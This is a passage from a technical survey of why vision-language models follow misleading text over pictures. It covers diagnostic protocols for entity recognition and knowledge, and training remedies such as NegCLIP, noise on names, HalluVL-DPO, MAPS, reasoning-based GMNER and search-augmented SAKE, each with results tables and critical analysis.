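
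*Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) separates recognition from knowledge by first asking models to name the celebrity, landmark, painting or logo in a picture. It then asks factual questions about the subjects each model named correctly, once with the name ("Who is the spouse of Robin Williams?") and once with the picture ("Who is the spouse of the subject of this image?"). LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 45.3% correctly with the name and 27.6% with the picture. For Qwen2-VL, the figures were 47.6% and 43.3%. A model can recognise someone and know a fact about them, yet fail to connect the two. A common mistake was to name the person in the picture instead of their spouse.

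Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, turned this into a full protocol in July 2026, using the same dataset (PopVQA) and questions about plants and animals from iNaturalist:

1. Replace the picture with a white canvas and ask the question. Discard the question if any of the tested models gets it right.
2. Show the picture and ask whether it shows the entity, using the true name. Ask three more times with the names of other entities of the same kind, such as other mammals.
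3. Count the entity as recognised only if the model says yes to the true name and no to all three others. Otherwise, label the case "unknown entity".
4. If the model recognises the entity but answers the original question wrongly, ask again with the name in the question. A right answer now means that the model knew the fact but could not reach it from the picture. A wrong one means that it probably did not know the fact.

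The three false names make the test much harder to pass by accident. A model that always says yes fails every time, and one that guesses at random passes only (1/2)⁴, or about 6%, of the time. To study poor images, Vo and colleagues also degraded pictures step by step until the model stopped recognising the entity. Because these cases were created artificially, they can't be used to estimate how common poor images are.

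The table shows the results for four open models, as ranges across the models, without the degraded pictures.

| Outcome | PopVQA | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|
| Entity not recognised | 9.2–22.7% | 6.4–26.4% |
| Fact known but not reached from the picture | 14.4–21.0% | 13.0–21.3% |
| Fact not known | 36.8–37.7% | 50.7–63.8% |

Missing facts were therefore the most common problem, but the protocol probably overstates how well the models recognise entities. The false names are chosen at random, so a model could pass by telling a whale from a mouse without identifying the species of whale. Using the names of similar-looking entities would make the test stricter.

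Accepting a name is also much easier than producing one. When Cohen and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL to name PopVQA's 15,395 entities, it identified 3,143, about 20%. The models that Vo and colleagues tested failed the yes/no check on at most 22.7% of the PopVQA questions they kept. The different models and question selections explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it.

### When the model cannot recall the name

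*Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, from November 2026, came to a different conclusion by checking which entity the model had named. The researchers gave four reasoning models 1,257 questions from ViQuAE, a dataset of questions about entities that only the picture identifies. Another language model read the reasoning behind each wrong answer and judged whether the tested model had mistaken the entity for something else.

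On average, 76.3% of the errors were such misrecognitions. When the researchers replaced the picture with the entity's name, the models answered 84.9% of these questions correctly. So about 65% of all the errors (0.763 × 0.849) came from questions the models could answer when given the entity's name.

The two results do not contradict each other, because this study used newer models and different questions. The studies also define recognition differently. If a model accepts "Mukden Palace" when someone suggests it but otherwise identifies the building as the Forbidden City, it passes the July check, but its answer counts as a misrecognition under the November definition. The November definition is the relevant one for a user who asks "What is this building?"

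The 84.9% shows that the models knew the facts, but not that they could have recognised the entities. A second experiment therefore used only pictures that a model had identified correctly in one to seven of eight attempts, so the model must have been able to recall the name at least sometimes. The researchers took a failed attempt, inserted a sentence into the reasoning just before the first wrong guess, and let the model continue.

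The sentence either described the picture in general terms or gave a clue, a distinctive detail that points to the entity. For a painting of two bearded men in robes, the clue might be the keys beside one of them, the traditional sign of Saint Peter. GPT-6.1 Sol was given the right answer and proposed the clues. The researchers kept a clue only if it was visible in the picture, did not give the answer away, and was enough for another model to name the entity without seeing the picture.

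Compared with inserting nothing, inserting a clue raised the share of correct identifications by 13.3 points, and inserting a general description raised it by 2.1 points. When the sentence came just after the wrong guess instead, the clue still added 7.2 points, but the description lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. More information about the scene therefore helped little unless it included the right detail.

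These gains probably overstate what the models could achieve by looking more carefully. When a clue is enough to identify the entity by itself, the model may have answered from the clue's text without looking at the picture again. Pointing the model to a region instead ("look at the objects beside the seated man") would test whether it can find and interpret the detail itself. The paper's training method, ClueRL, rewards models for finding such clues on their own.

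A model that cannot recall a name may use the name in the post instead, and a conflict test would count this error as prior adherence. But making the model rely less on the text would only replace the wrong name with another guess or no answer. The model needs help recalling the name, for example from a search or a closer look at distinctive details.

Many apparent prior errors on named entities are probably of this kind. The 76.3% figure can't be used to estimate how many, because the ViQuAE questions, unlike the Iggy post, do not suggest a wrong name. To find out, a tester would have to repeat the earlier knowledge check for each conflict error, but ask the model to name the person instead of offering it a name.

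### Choosing a confirming test

| Observed pattern | Likely cause | Confirming test |
|---|---|---|
| The model repeats its blind answer, but answers correctly when the text is neutral | Textual prior | Reword the text to weaken the prior. The answer should change more often than after an equally heavy rewording that leaves the prior alone |
| It is also wrong when the text is neutral, and cannot describe the relevant detail | Poor perception | Enlarge or crop the detail and ask an open question about it |
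| It says yes to false names as well as the true one | Habit of agreeing | Ask the same question in a form whose right answer is "no" |
| It accepts the true name and rejects similar ones, but cannot produce the name itself | Failure to recall the name | Point to a distinctive detail without naming the entity |
| It cannot pick out the true name even in several clear photographs | Unknown entity | Supply a labelled reference photograph and see whether it can then match the two |
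| It names the entity but gets a fact about it wrong | Missing fact, or failure to reach it from the picture | Put the name in the question. A right answer rules out a missing fact |

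## Changing the training data or the training objective

Once tests confirm that a model relies on a textual prior, its developers can retrain it. They can change the training examples, the loss or the answers that training rewards, or they can teach the model facts that weaken the prior. Each approach has reduced the errors it was designed to reduce, but some have also caused models to get questions wrong that they used to answer correctly.

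### Captions that share their nouns

Contrastive models can rely on nouns because few captions in a random batch have the same ones. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore created such captions and fine-tuned CLIP on them. The method, called NegCLIP, has three steps:

1. For each caption, a program swaps two nouns, two verb phrases or two other elements of the same kind. "The horse is eating the grass and the zebra is drinking the water" might become "The zebra is eating the grass and the horse is drinking the water".
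2. For each picture, the program adds one of the three most similar pictures in the dataset to the batch, along with its captions.
3. The model compares every picture with all the real and altered captions. The altered ones count only when the model picks a caption for a picture, since no picture matches them.

A model that recognises only nouns cannot tell a real caption from its altered copy, so its loss no longer falls close to zero.

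NegCLIP correctly answered 81% of the relation items in the ARO benchmark, compared with 63% for the original CLIP, and 71% of the attribute items, compared with 62%. It picked the original COCO caption over four rearranged versions 86% of the time, up from 46%. Its performance on ordinary classification and retrieval did not fall substantially.

Some of these gains may not come from using the picture, because many of the altered captions are as implausible as ARO's caption about grass eating a horse. Since altered captions never match a picture in training, the text encoder can reduce the loss by learning which captions sound wrong and moving their vectors away from those of all pictures. This would also raise scores on much of ARO. The largest gain was on the rearranged captions, many of which are ungrammatical.

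A tester can measure this problem with a blind run, giving each pair of captions to a text-only language model and counting how often that model assigns the real caption the higher probability. If it does so for 80% of the pairs, a score of 81% is poor evidence that a contrastive model uses the picture to distinguish relations.

Better negatives are captions that are true of another picture in the batch, like the earlier captions about girls sitting or lying on the grass. Each caption is right for one picture and wrong for the other, so a model can't tell from the wording alone whether it matches.

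### Hiding frequent words

Developers can also make nouns less useful by hiding some of them during training. A simple rule, used in the early word-vector method word2vec, hides common words more often than rare ones. It keeps a word with probability √(t/f), where f is the word's share of all words and t is a threshold. If t is 0.0001, a noun that makes up 1% of all words stays 10% of the time, and one that makes up 0.01% always stays.

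Applying this rule to captions could make the noun shortcut worse. The most frequent words include prepositions such as "on", which express relations. A preposition that makes up 4% of all words would stay only 5% of the time, while rare nouns, which identify a picture best, would always remain. A rule meant to weaken the shortcut should therefore hide only nouns, including some rare ones.

### Training only on questions that need the image

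Blind runs can filter training data as well as tests. In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini only the text of 263,071 training questions about videos and images, and discarded the 30.9% that it answered correctly. They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the remaining 181,710 questions with reinforcement learning. The table shows the trained model's accuracy on three video tests, with 64 frames per video.

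| Training data | VideoMME | VideoMMMU | MMVU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 62.3 | 46.6 | 62.6 | 57.2 |
| All questions | 61.2 | 45.4 | 53.2 | 53.3 |
| Filtered questions | 63.4 | 49.4 | 65.6 | 59.5 |

On the test questions that GPT-5-mini could not answer blind, average accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.9% with the filtered data and fell to 42.9% with all the data. Accuracy on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with still images, also rose with the filtered data, from 56.7% to 58.7%.

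The comparison probably overstates the benefit of filtering. The middle row shows Video-R1, an existing model that also had supervised training before the reinforcement learning. A version of the original model with only supervised training scored 55.4% on MMVU, so supervised training may explain much of the drop there. MMVU accounts for two-thirds of the difference between the two trained models' averages.

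The filter may also help by removing easy questions, whether or not their text gives the answer away. Removing the same number of easy questions that require the video instead would show how much this matters.

For posts with pictures, the names are supposed to come from the text, so the filter should not discard a post just because a text-only model finds the right names. The shortcut to remove is the link between a name and a box. To remove it, the training data could include, for each name, some posts whose pictures show the person and others whose pictures do not, with similar wording in both groups.

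### Noise on names

Ghaddar and colleagues left the training sentences unchanged and made the names in them less reliable. Their method adds noise to a name's vectors, and the noise itself is learned:

1. Find names with at least three ordinary words just before or after them. In the CoNLL-2003 news collection, about 35% of names qualify.
2. In each pass through the data, select about 80% of these names and pick a wrong type for each at random. For "New York", this might be "person".
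3. Add a noise vector that stands for the change from location to person. Each ordered pair of types has its own vector, so four types require 12.
4. Train the tagger to give the true type, location, despite the noise.
5. Train the noise vectors, together with a small extra output layer, to produce the wrong type.

The tagger keeps its usual loss. The noise vectors and the extra layer have a separate one, summed over the words of the altered names:

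noise loss = −Σ ln p′(wrong type)

Here p′ is the probability from the extra layer. The noise is trained to make a place name look like a person's name, which encourages the tagger to rely on the surrounding words.

In principle, the tagger could infer the true type from the vector, since the one for "location to person" indicates that the true type is location. But the test names contain no noise, so this shortcut could not have improved the test scores.

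The table shows F1 scores for BERT-large, including scores for two simpler remedies. Masking adds copies of training sentences with the name replaced by a blank. Freezing leaves the lower half of BERT unchanged during fine-tuning, to preserve what it had learned about context.

| Training | News test | NRB | Control set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.8 | 75.6 | 98.6 |
| Masking | 92.9 | 82.9 | 98.4 |
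| Freezing | 92.7 | 83.1 | 98.4 |
| Noise | 92.7 | 86.1 | 98.3 |
| All three | 92.8 | 89.7 | 97.9 |

The noise removed about 43% of the shortfall on NRB, which tests names that don't have their usual type, and hardly changed the other scores. On the larger OntoNotes collection, it raised the NRB score from 75.4 to 85.8.

Ghaddar and colleagues also shuffled the names in the news test regardless of type, so that a place name might appear where a person's name belonged. Ordinary BERT-large scored 25.5 on this version, against 32.0 after training with noise and 38.6 with all three remedies. Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable, because a sentence like "James won the league" does not show whether the winner is a person or a team.

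In seven other languages, the three remedies together raised fine-tuned BERT models' scores on translated versions of NRB by 2.8 to 9.9 points. Scores on the ordinary tests fell by 0.6 to 1.5 points, somewhat more than in English.

These taggers used only text, so the method would need changes for posts with pictures. Many captions are too short to have three ordinary words beside a name. Noise would also make the name less reliable, but the tagger might then rely on the other words instead of the picture. Developers would have to include training posts in which only the picture reveals the type.

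### Two remedies for an artificial shortcut

The handwritten-digit experiment is a harder test of a training objective because the digits identify each picture perfectly. Bleeker and colleagues tried two additions to the contrastive loss.

Latent target decoding makes the caption's vector preserve more of the caption. A small decoder has to predict, from this vector, the caption's vector in Sentence-BERT, a separate model of sentence meaning. If the caption encoder kept only the digits, the decoder would fail and the loss would rise.

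Implicit feature modification weakens whatever cue the model is currently using. It lowers the similarity of each matching pair by a small amount ε, raises the similarity of mismatched pairs by ε, and adds the loss on these altered values to the ordinary loss. This encourages the model to learn additional features that distinguish matching pairs from mismatched ones.

The digits lowered performance, and the table shows how much of that loss each method recovered. For example, training CLIP on Flickr30k with digits lowered its retrieval score from 543.5 to 436.2. Latent target decoding raised it to 463.6, recovering 27.4 of the 107.3 lost points, or 26%.

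| Model and dataset | Latent target decoding | Implicit feature modification |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 26% | 55% |
| CLIP, COCO | 25% | 26% |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 67% | 0% |
| VSE++, COCO | 19% | 0% |

Implicit feature modification helped CLIP, which had already learned other features, but not VSE++, which started from scratch. One possible reason is that a small ε hardly weakens a perfect cue. In the earlier batch of four pictures, suppose the digits give matching pairs a similarity of 1 and the others 0. With ε = 0.1, these become 0.9 and 0.1. At a temperature of 0.07, the loss is still about 0.00003, which leaves little training signal for learning other features.

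Latent target decoding helped both models, but in three of the four cases it recovered less than half of the lost performance. It directly constrains only the caption encoder, so the image encoder can still rely on the digits. On data without digits, latent target decoding had almost no effect on CLIP and slightly improved VSE++, while implicit feature modification slightly lowered VSE++'s scores.

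### Penalising answers from incidental context

Counterfactual training targets particular cues in the text or picture. Wu, Huang and Wu (2025), in *Beyond Spurious Signals*, applied it to detecting sarcasm and sentiment in posts with pictures. In their sarcasm data, the word "weather" and pictures of ceramic mugs often appeared in sarcastic posts, so a model could learn to treat them as signs of sarcasm.

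Their method uses a multimodal language model to find and mask the core meaning of the text, which leaves only incidental context. It does the same for the picture by masking the regions that receive the most attention. The loss for one post is then

loss = −ln P(y | i, t) − ln P(ŷ | î) − ln P(ŷ | t̂)

Here i and t are the full image and text, î and t̂ are what remains of them after masking, y is the right label and ŷ is a wrong one. The first term rewards the model for predicting the right label from the full post. The other two penalise it for predicting that label from the remaining context of the image or the text alone.

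Suppose the model gives the right label a probability of 0.8 for the full post, 0.5 for the masked image and 0.6 for the masked text. The wrong label then has probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 for the masked inputs, so the loss is 0.22 + 0.69 + 0.92 = 1.83. The method includes a masked input only if masking lowers the right label's probability by a margin of 0.1.

This loss rewards confidence in the wrong label instead of uncertainty, because its last term reaches zero only when the model is certain of the wrong label after seeing the masked text. If "weather" remains in the masked text of many sarcastic posts, the model may learn another shortcut, that the word means a post is not sarcastic. Training the model to give both labels a probability of 0.5 for masked inputs would avoid this.

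This training improved accuracy only slightly. On sarcasm, Qwen2-VL-7B rose from 86.7% to 88.1% and InternVL2.5-4B from 85.8% to 86.3%. On sentiment, Qwen2-VL's accuracy rose from 69.8% to 70.8%, but its macro F1 fell from 61.2 to 60.6. A more elaborate version, with separate models for text and image bias, reached 88.4% on sarcasm and 72.1% on sentiment with Qwen2-VL, but took about three times as much compute to train and run.

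All of these scores come from standard test sets, where the incidental cues may still predict the right answer. A better test would pair the same cues with the opposite label, for example by collecting sincere posts about the weather. Wu and colleagues did not test entity recognition, where the method would be harder to apply. In a post about Iggy, the name creates the misleading expectation but is also what the model has to recognise, so it can't be masked without removing the task.

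### Preferring answers that fit the picture

Preference training shows a model two answers to the same question and makes one more probable relative to the other. Khayatan and colleagues used it in HalluVL-DPO to teach models to reject false presuppositions, such as a question about the logo on a cap that is not there. Each model supplied most of its own training answers:

1. An image generator draws a scene, and a grounding model checks which objects are present.
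2. Another language model writes questions about present and absent objects.
3. The model being trained answers each question with a hint about what the picture contains. A correct hint helps to produce the preferred answer and a false hint the rejected one.
4. A program keeps the pair if the two answers differ enough.
5. Another language model gives the pair a weight w from 1 to 3. Near-paraphrases get 1, and pairs in which only one answer mentions an absent object get 3.

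Let r₊ be the natural logarithm of how many times more probable the preferred answer has become since training began, and r₋ the same for the rejected answer. The loss for one pair is

loss = −w × ln σ(β × (r₊ − r₋))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and β = 0.1. At the start, both r values are zero, so the loss is 0.69w. If the preferred answer becomes 100 times as probable and the rejected one 100 times less probable, r₊ − r₋ is 9.2 and the loss falls to 0.34w. A pair with a weight of 3 therefore has three times the influence of one with a weight of 1, before an adjustment that keeps the average weight equal across question types.

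The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after weighted training. The first three rows are from HalluScope and the last two from CP-Bench.

| Question | Qwen2-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Is it there? (present object) | 93.3 → 92.0 | 94.9 → 84.3 |
| Is it there? (plausible absent object) | 85.3 → 84.8 | 58.5 → 81.3 |
| False presupposition | 58.0 → 82.8 | 5.9 → 84.7 |
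| False presupposition, CP-Bench | 19.2 → 75.0 | 0.5 → 73.5 |
| True presupposition, CP-Bench | 88.0 → 69.6 | 100 → 72.4 |

The average of the two CP-Bench scores rose from about 54% to 72% for Qwen2-VL and from 50% to 73% for LLaVA, so the models did not simply learn to dispute everything. But they became much more likely to dispute questions about objects that were there. Qwen2-VL still recognised present objects when asked directly, so its problem seems to be a new tendency to dispute questions that presuppose something.

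Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often users ask about absent things. If a share q of questions has a false presupposition, Qwen2-VL's expected accuracy on CP-Bench questions is 88.0 − 68.8q before training and 69.6 + 5.4q after it. Training raises accuracy only if q is above about 25%. The threshold would be lower if accepting a false premise did more harm than disputing a true one.

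The choice of pairs strongly affects this balance. When Khayatan and colleagues trained LLaVA only on pairs with a weight of 3, it recognised 74.7% of the objects present, compared with 88.4% when they used only pairs with a weight of 2. In many of the high-contrast pairs, the preferred answer denied that an object was present, so the model learned to deny objects too often.

Training on descriptions introduced another shortcut, length. With the simplest kind of hint, Qwen2-VL's preferred descriptions averaged 95 tokens and the rejected ones 185. A model trained only on these pairs shortened its captions by more than 70%, so they contained fewer false details but also fewer true ones. Adding hints to both answers, or inserting a false detail partway through an existing description, made the lengths nearly equal.

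In the most broadly useful pairs, both answers recognized an object that was in the image but gave it different attributes, such as blue lights in one and white lights in the other. Leaving these pairs out reduced performance on every benchmark in the comparison. As with captions that share their nouns, a model cannot choose between the answers by checking whether the named object is present.

### Adding rare facts

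Ma and colleagues, who built ViSiP-Bench, tried to weaken priors without penalising the answers that the priors suggest. Their method, MAPS, teaches a model that exceptions exist:

1. For each common expectation, such as that water flows downward, Claude Opus 4.7 writes a question with ten possible answers.
2. The model to be repaired answers without a picture, and the researchers record the probability of each option.
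3. They select the expectations for which one option has a probability above 0.90.
4. For each of these, Claude writes 20 single-sentence descriptions of rare but real exceptions, such as a magic show in which water seems to flow upward.
5. They fine-tune the model on these sentences for two passes, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

The table compares MAPS on Qwen3-VL-8B with two methods that penalise priors. Post-hoc debiasing lowers the probability of answers that the model would give with an empty image. NaPO uses preference training to favour answers based on the picture. "Blind correct" is the number of ViSiP-Bench's 4,500 items that the model got right without the picture. All the other figures are percentages. MMMU-Pro and RealWorldQA are general tests.

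| Method | Prior adherence | Filtered accuracy | Blind correct | MMMU-Pro | RealWorldQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7 | 51.3 | 147 | 55.9 | 71.5 |
| Post-hoc debiasing | 32.1 | 61.9 | 385 | 41.9 | 53.1 |
| NaPO | 37.1 | 57.3 | 209 | 49.5 | 66.0 |
| MAPS | 35.1 | 59.0 | 154 | 56.8 | 71.7 |

Post-hoc debiasing is the best method judged by adherence alone, but the blind results suggest that it achieved this partly by damaging the model's ordinary knowledge. A model with sound priors should get nearly every ViSiP-Bench item wrong without the picture, while random guessing would get about 1,125 right. Post-hoc debiasing raised the model's score without the picture from 147 to 385, which is 24% of the way to the score expected from guessing.

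This rise cannot reflect better vision, because the model had no picture. The model may have lost the association between watermelons and roundness, or learned to choose unusual answers whatever the question. Either change would lower its accuracy on ordinary pictures, and its accuracy on RealWorldQA did fall by 18 points. Damaged priors can also lower adherence even if vision doesn't improve, because a model that answers more randomly without the picture is less likely to give the same answer with it.

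MAPS added only seven blind correct answers and barely changed the two general scores. On six other models, it lowered adherence by 3.4 to 8.1 points and changed no general score by more than 0.9 points. The improvement is moderate, since Qwen3-VL-8B still kept its blind answer on more than a third of the filtered items.

Training on true sentences can still harm a model if they target weak expectations. When Ma and colleagues lowered the selection threshold from 0.90 to 0.50 with the same amount of training data, adherence fell slightly further, to 33.1%, but blind correct answers rose to 218 and accuracy on MMMU-Pro fell to 50.9%. A model that only weakly predicts the usual case may start to predict the exception instead.

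Surprisingly, fine-tuning on sentences without pictures helped a model follow pictures. One explanation is that the model already detected the unusual detail but assigned it too low a probability to report it. Fine-tuning on ordinary facts, or on exceptions to unrelated expectations, would test whether the improvement depends on the particular exceptions used.

### Checking a repair

A retrained model needs testing on ordinary items, because these are usually far more common than conflicts. Suppose 2% of posts contain a conflict and a remedy raises accuracy on them by 10 points. This adds 0.2 points to overall accuracy, so a loss of about 0.2 points on the other posts would cancel the gain. A small test on ordinary posts could easily miss such a loss. At 90% accuracy, even a test of 10,000 posts has a standard error of 0.3 points, although comparing the two models post by post is more precise.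 The tester should also repeat the blind run, as Ma and colleagues did, to check whether the model has kept its ordinary textual priors.

The test also needs entities that did not appear in the retraining. If several training posts mention Iggy beside someone else's photograph, a model may simply learn to output "None" for Iggy. Splitting the data by post does not prevent this, because the same name can occur in both the training and test sets. The tester should split the data by entity instead. The same problem can arise with common expectations. Ma and colleagues kept the training sentences for MAPS separate from the scenes in ViSiP-Bench, but both appear to concern the same expectations. Leaving some expectations out of the training would show whether the model had become better at following pictures in general.

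Finally, the test should include a kind of conflict that the training did not. HalluVL-DPO greatly improved Qwen2-VL's handling of false presuppositions, but the model's score on HallusionBench, which uses other kinds of misleading text and images, rose only from 151.2 to 153.6 out of 300. A model retrained on posts with the wrong name could be tested, for example, on pictures with a misleading name printed in them and on questions that assume an absent person is there.

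## Training the model to check names against the image

A more direct remedy for the Iggy error is to make the model decide whether a name is visible before it draws a box. Ma, Zhang and colleagues, who described the error, train a model to write out this check before it answers. Their method, Modality-aware Consistency Reasoning, requires four decisions, which they call constraints:

1. **Name.** Which names does the text contain? Names that only the picture suggests do not count.
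2. **Type.** Is each one a person, an organisation, a location or something else? The model should decide mainly from the text and use the picture when the text is not enough.
3. **Visibility.** Does the picture show it?
4. **Location.** If it is visible, where is it? If not, the answer is "None".

For the earlier post about Spurs and the Premier League, the model should list both as organisations, note that only Spurs is visible in the image, through its logo, and then give the locations.

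### The supervised stage

The training posts came with correct triples but no reasoning, so Ma and colleagues gave the posts and triples to larger models, including DeepSeek and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and asked for reasoning that led to the triples. They also used templates to produce more examples. Some of the reasoning is written as labelled fields, some as answers to a series of questions, and some as ordinary prose.

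Fine-tuning then teaches the model to produce the reasoning z first and the answer y second:

loss = −ln p(z | text, image) − ln p(y | text, image, z)

The variety of styles helps in the next stage, where the model generates several responses to the same post and learns by comparing them. If the responses were nearly identical, it would have little to compare.

### The reinforcement stage

The model writes eight responses to each post, and a program scores the triples in each response. The program does not score the reasoning. There are five rewards:

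- **Count** is 1 if the number of names is right. In a post with two names, each extra name costs 0.4 and one missing name costs 0.5.
- **Span** measures how well the listed names match the correct ones. The program pairs them up and calculates an F1 score for the words in each pair. "League" instead of "Premier League" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so it scores 0.67.
- **Type** is the share of paired names with the right type.
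- **Visibility** is the share of paired names for which the model correctly chose between a box and "None", wherever it put the box.
- **Box** depends on the overlap (intersection over union) between the predicted and correct boxes. With a threshold σ, the score is max(0, (overlap − σ) / (1 − σ)).

The total is a weighted sum. The paper does not state the weights or the threshold, so suppose each weight is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.5. A box for Spurs with an overlap of 0.7 then scores (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4.

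The table shows the rewards for four possible responses, all with this same box for Spurs. Response A is otherwise perfect. B adds a false box for the Premier League, C leaves the Premier League out, and D adds the same false box as B and also calls the league a location. The calculation assumes that the box reward covers only names that have a correct box, though the published formula doesn't make this clear.

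| Reward | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Span | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Type | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Visibility | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Box | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.68 |

The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each response with the others for the same post:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

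Here the average is 0.78 and the standard deviation is 0.07, so A has an advantage of about +1.4, B and C have 0, and D has −1.4. Training makes A more probable and D less probable. Comparing rewards within the group matters because a reward of 0.88 could be the best on a hard post and the worst on an easy one.

In this example, leaving out the Premier League carries the same penalty as drawing a false box for it. The usual F1 score is higher for the omission (0.67 for C) than for the false box (0.50 for B). A model could therefore learn to leave out uncertain names. Ma and colleagues added the count reward because the supervised stage had made their model list too few names.

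They also train only on posts where the eight rewards vary enough, the best reward is at least 0.8, and the median is between 0.08 and 0.6. With equal weights, this filter would discard the post in the example, whose median is 0.78. A false box for one of two names lowers the reward by only 0.1, so the filter would tend to remove posts where false boxes were the model's only difficulty. A larger weight on visibility would reduce this problem.

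### Results

The table shows F1 scores on Twitter-GMNER for systems built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It also includes results from Tang and colleagues, who developed SAKE, and from *E2E-GMNER*. Scores in the last column are calculated without regard to entity types.

| Training | Full triple | Name and type | Name and location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning (Ma and colleagues) | 62.7 | 82.2 | 65.1 |
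| Supervised stage only | 68.6 | 81.8 | 71.5 |
| Both stages | 70.6 | 82.8 | 73.4 |
| Plain fine-tuning (Tang and colleagues) | 68.5 | 82.3 | 71.7 |
| Plain fine-tuning, then GRPO (Tang and colleagues) | 69.7 | 82.6 | 73.1 |
| E2E-GMNER | 63.9 | 77.7 | 66.1 |
| SAKE | 75.6 | 87.0 | 78.8 |

Ma and colleagues' method scored 7.9 points higher than their plain fine-tuning baseline. Almost all of the gain came from more accurate locations. The score for names and types, which a remedy for the Iggy error should improve, rose by only 0.6 points.

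The three measures for text-only entities (N-Pre, N-Rec and N-F1) each rose by nearly 14 points. About 59% of the names in the test set are text-only, so a model could raise its recall by answering "None" more often. That would not normally raise N-Pre, the share of "None" answers that are right, so the model seems to have become better at telling which named entities appear in the image. N-Pre remained well above N-Rec, and some of the text-only entities the model missed may be names it left out.

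The N-Rate, which measures names added from outside the post, fell to 0.1%, or three names in the whole test. Ma and colleagues compare this only with the rate for a model that had seen worked examples, and do not report the rate after plain fine-tuning. That rate was probably low too, because the plainly fine-tuned model was slightly more precise on names and types (83.0%) than the one trained with their method (82.6%).

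The improvement was less consistent on GREC, where some descriptions match nothing in the picture. The model correctly drew no box for 74.7% of these descriptions on one test set, up from 70.6%, and for 69.7% on the other, down from 70.2%. On this task, the method mainly taught the model to draw better boxes. When the described object was present, the model found it much more often, with gains of 9 to 10 points on both sets.

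### Which parts of the training helped

When Ma and colleagues skipped the supervised stage and used only reinforcement, F1 was only 51.7. GRPO can strengthen only what a model already does some of the time, and the original model rarely produced a good set of triples. *Be Faithful When Response* (2026) gives another reason to start with supervised examples: a model trained only with reinforcement can exploit language priors and produce fluent reasoning with no basis in the image. But the size of the drop depends on the set-up, as Tang and colleagues also applied GRPO directly to Qwen2.5-VL-7B and reached 64.3.

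The cleanest test of the reinforcement stage was to replace it with more supervised training on the same data. This raised F1 by only 0.2 points over the supervised stage, to 68.8, whereas reinforcement raised it by 2.0 points. Using a single style of reasoning gave an F1 of 69.2, and removing the step-by-step checks and warnings from the instructions gave 66.7.

These comparisons do not show how much of the 7.9-point gain came from checking names against the picture, because the plainly fine-tuned model saw less data. Ma and colleagues trained it on the 7,000 posts in Twitter-GMNER. For their own method, they added 6,856 items from a dataset of posts with several pictures and 14,000 descriptions from GREC, for a total of 55,712 examples with an average of two pieces of reasoning per item. The additional data gave the model more practice at drawing boxes and recognising when there was nothing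 to box. A fairer baseline would be a model fine-tuned on the answers from all three datasets, without the reasoning.

The baseline may also have been weak for other reasons. Tang and colleagues' plain fine-tuning of the same model scored 68.5, and adding GRPO raised this to 69.7. Ma and colleagues' method beats these scores by only 2.1 and 0.9 points. The two plain baselines were almost equal on names and types, so they differed mainly on locations, possibly because Ma and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, while Tang and colleagues appear to have trained the whole model. The teams' scoring may also differ, since Tang and colleagues accept a match with any one of several correct boxes. A stronger baseline might also shrink the 14-point gain on text-only entities.

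Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on what the model already knows, so it may fail on entities missing from the model's original training data. In one of their examples, the model did not know what "Ay Ziggy Zoomba" was and went wrong from the start. Requiring the model to check whether an unfamiliar name is visible does not teach it what the name refers to.

### Looking up unfamiliar names

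SAKE deals with missing knowledge by teaching the model when to search the web. The training has four steps:

1. The original model attempts each training post four times. If it never gets a name and type right, or never finds the correct region, the name receives a "search" tag. If it gets everything right all four times, the name receives a "no search" tag.
2. A larger model, Qwen3-VL-Plus, writes example solutions that follow the tags. For names with a search tag, it has to express uncertainty and then look them up.
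3. The model learns from 2,764 of these solutions.
4. Reinforcement uses the other 4,236 posts, on which the original model had mixed success.

The main reward is the F1 score of the answer. If the score is at least 0.8, the reward is reduced by 0.01 times the average number of searches per name, so an average of two searches reduces it by 0.02. Answers that score below 0.8 are not penalized for searching, because a penalty would discourage the model from searching before it had learned to use the results.

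After the supervised stage alone, SAKE searched 87% of the time but had an F1 of only 61.9, largely because it had copied the habit of searching without learning when a search was useful. Reinforcement learning lowered the search rate to 66% and raised F1 to 75.6. The model then searched on 72% of posts with unseen entities and 59% of other posts, so its searches were only somewhat selective. Without the search penalty, F1 was 75.9 and the search rate was 83%.

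Much of SAKE's advantage seems to come from the information it finds by searching. When Tang and colleagues trained a version on the larger model's ordinary reasoning, without the search tags, it never searched and scored 69.9. Ma and colleagues' method, which also relies on the model's own knowledge, scored a similar 70.6.

Searching and reasoning also introduced errors. In one case, SAKE matched a book in the picture to a similar-looking cover from the search results and invented a reason why the book's title was not visible. In another, it correctly located a person called Bruce, but changed to a wrong answer during a long chain of reasoning.

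### Deciding when the picture helps

E2E-GMNER learns from a larger model's written reasoning about whether the picture or background knowledge is useful for a given post, and it does not search. It also learns from slightly shifted and resized versions of the correct boxes, so that training does not penalise small differences in coordinates too heavily.

Its F1 of 63.9 fell to 62.6 without the reasoning and to 61.5 without the altered boxes. Removing the altered boxes lowered F1 more, although the paper's text describes the reasoning as more important. The quality of the reasoning also mattered. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote the training examples instead of the 72B version, F1 was 61.2, lower than with no reasoning.

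### Rewarding a distinctive clue

ClueRL, the training method from *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, is meant for models that have learned about an entity but fail to retrieve its name. It rewards them for finding the kind of clue that the researchers had inserted by hand.

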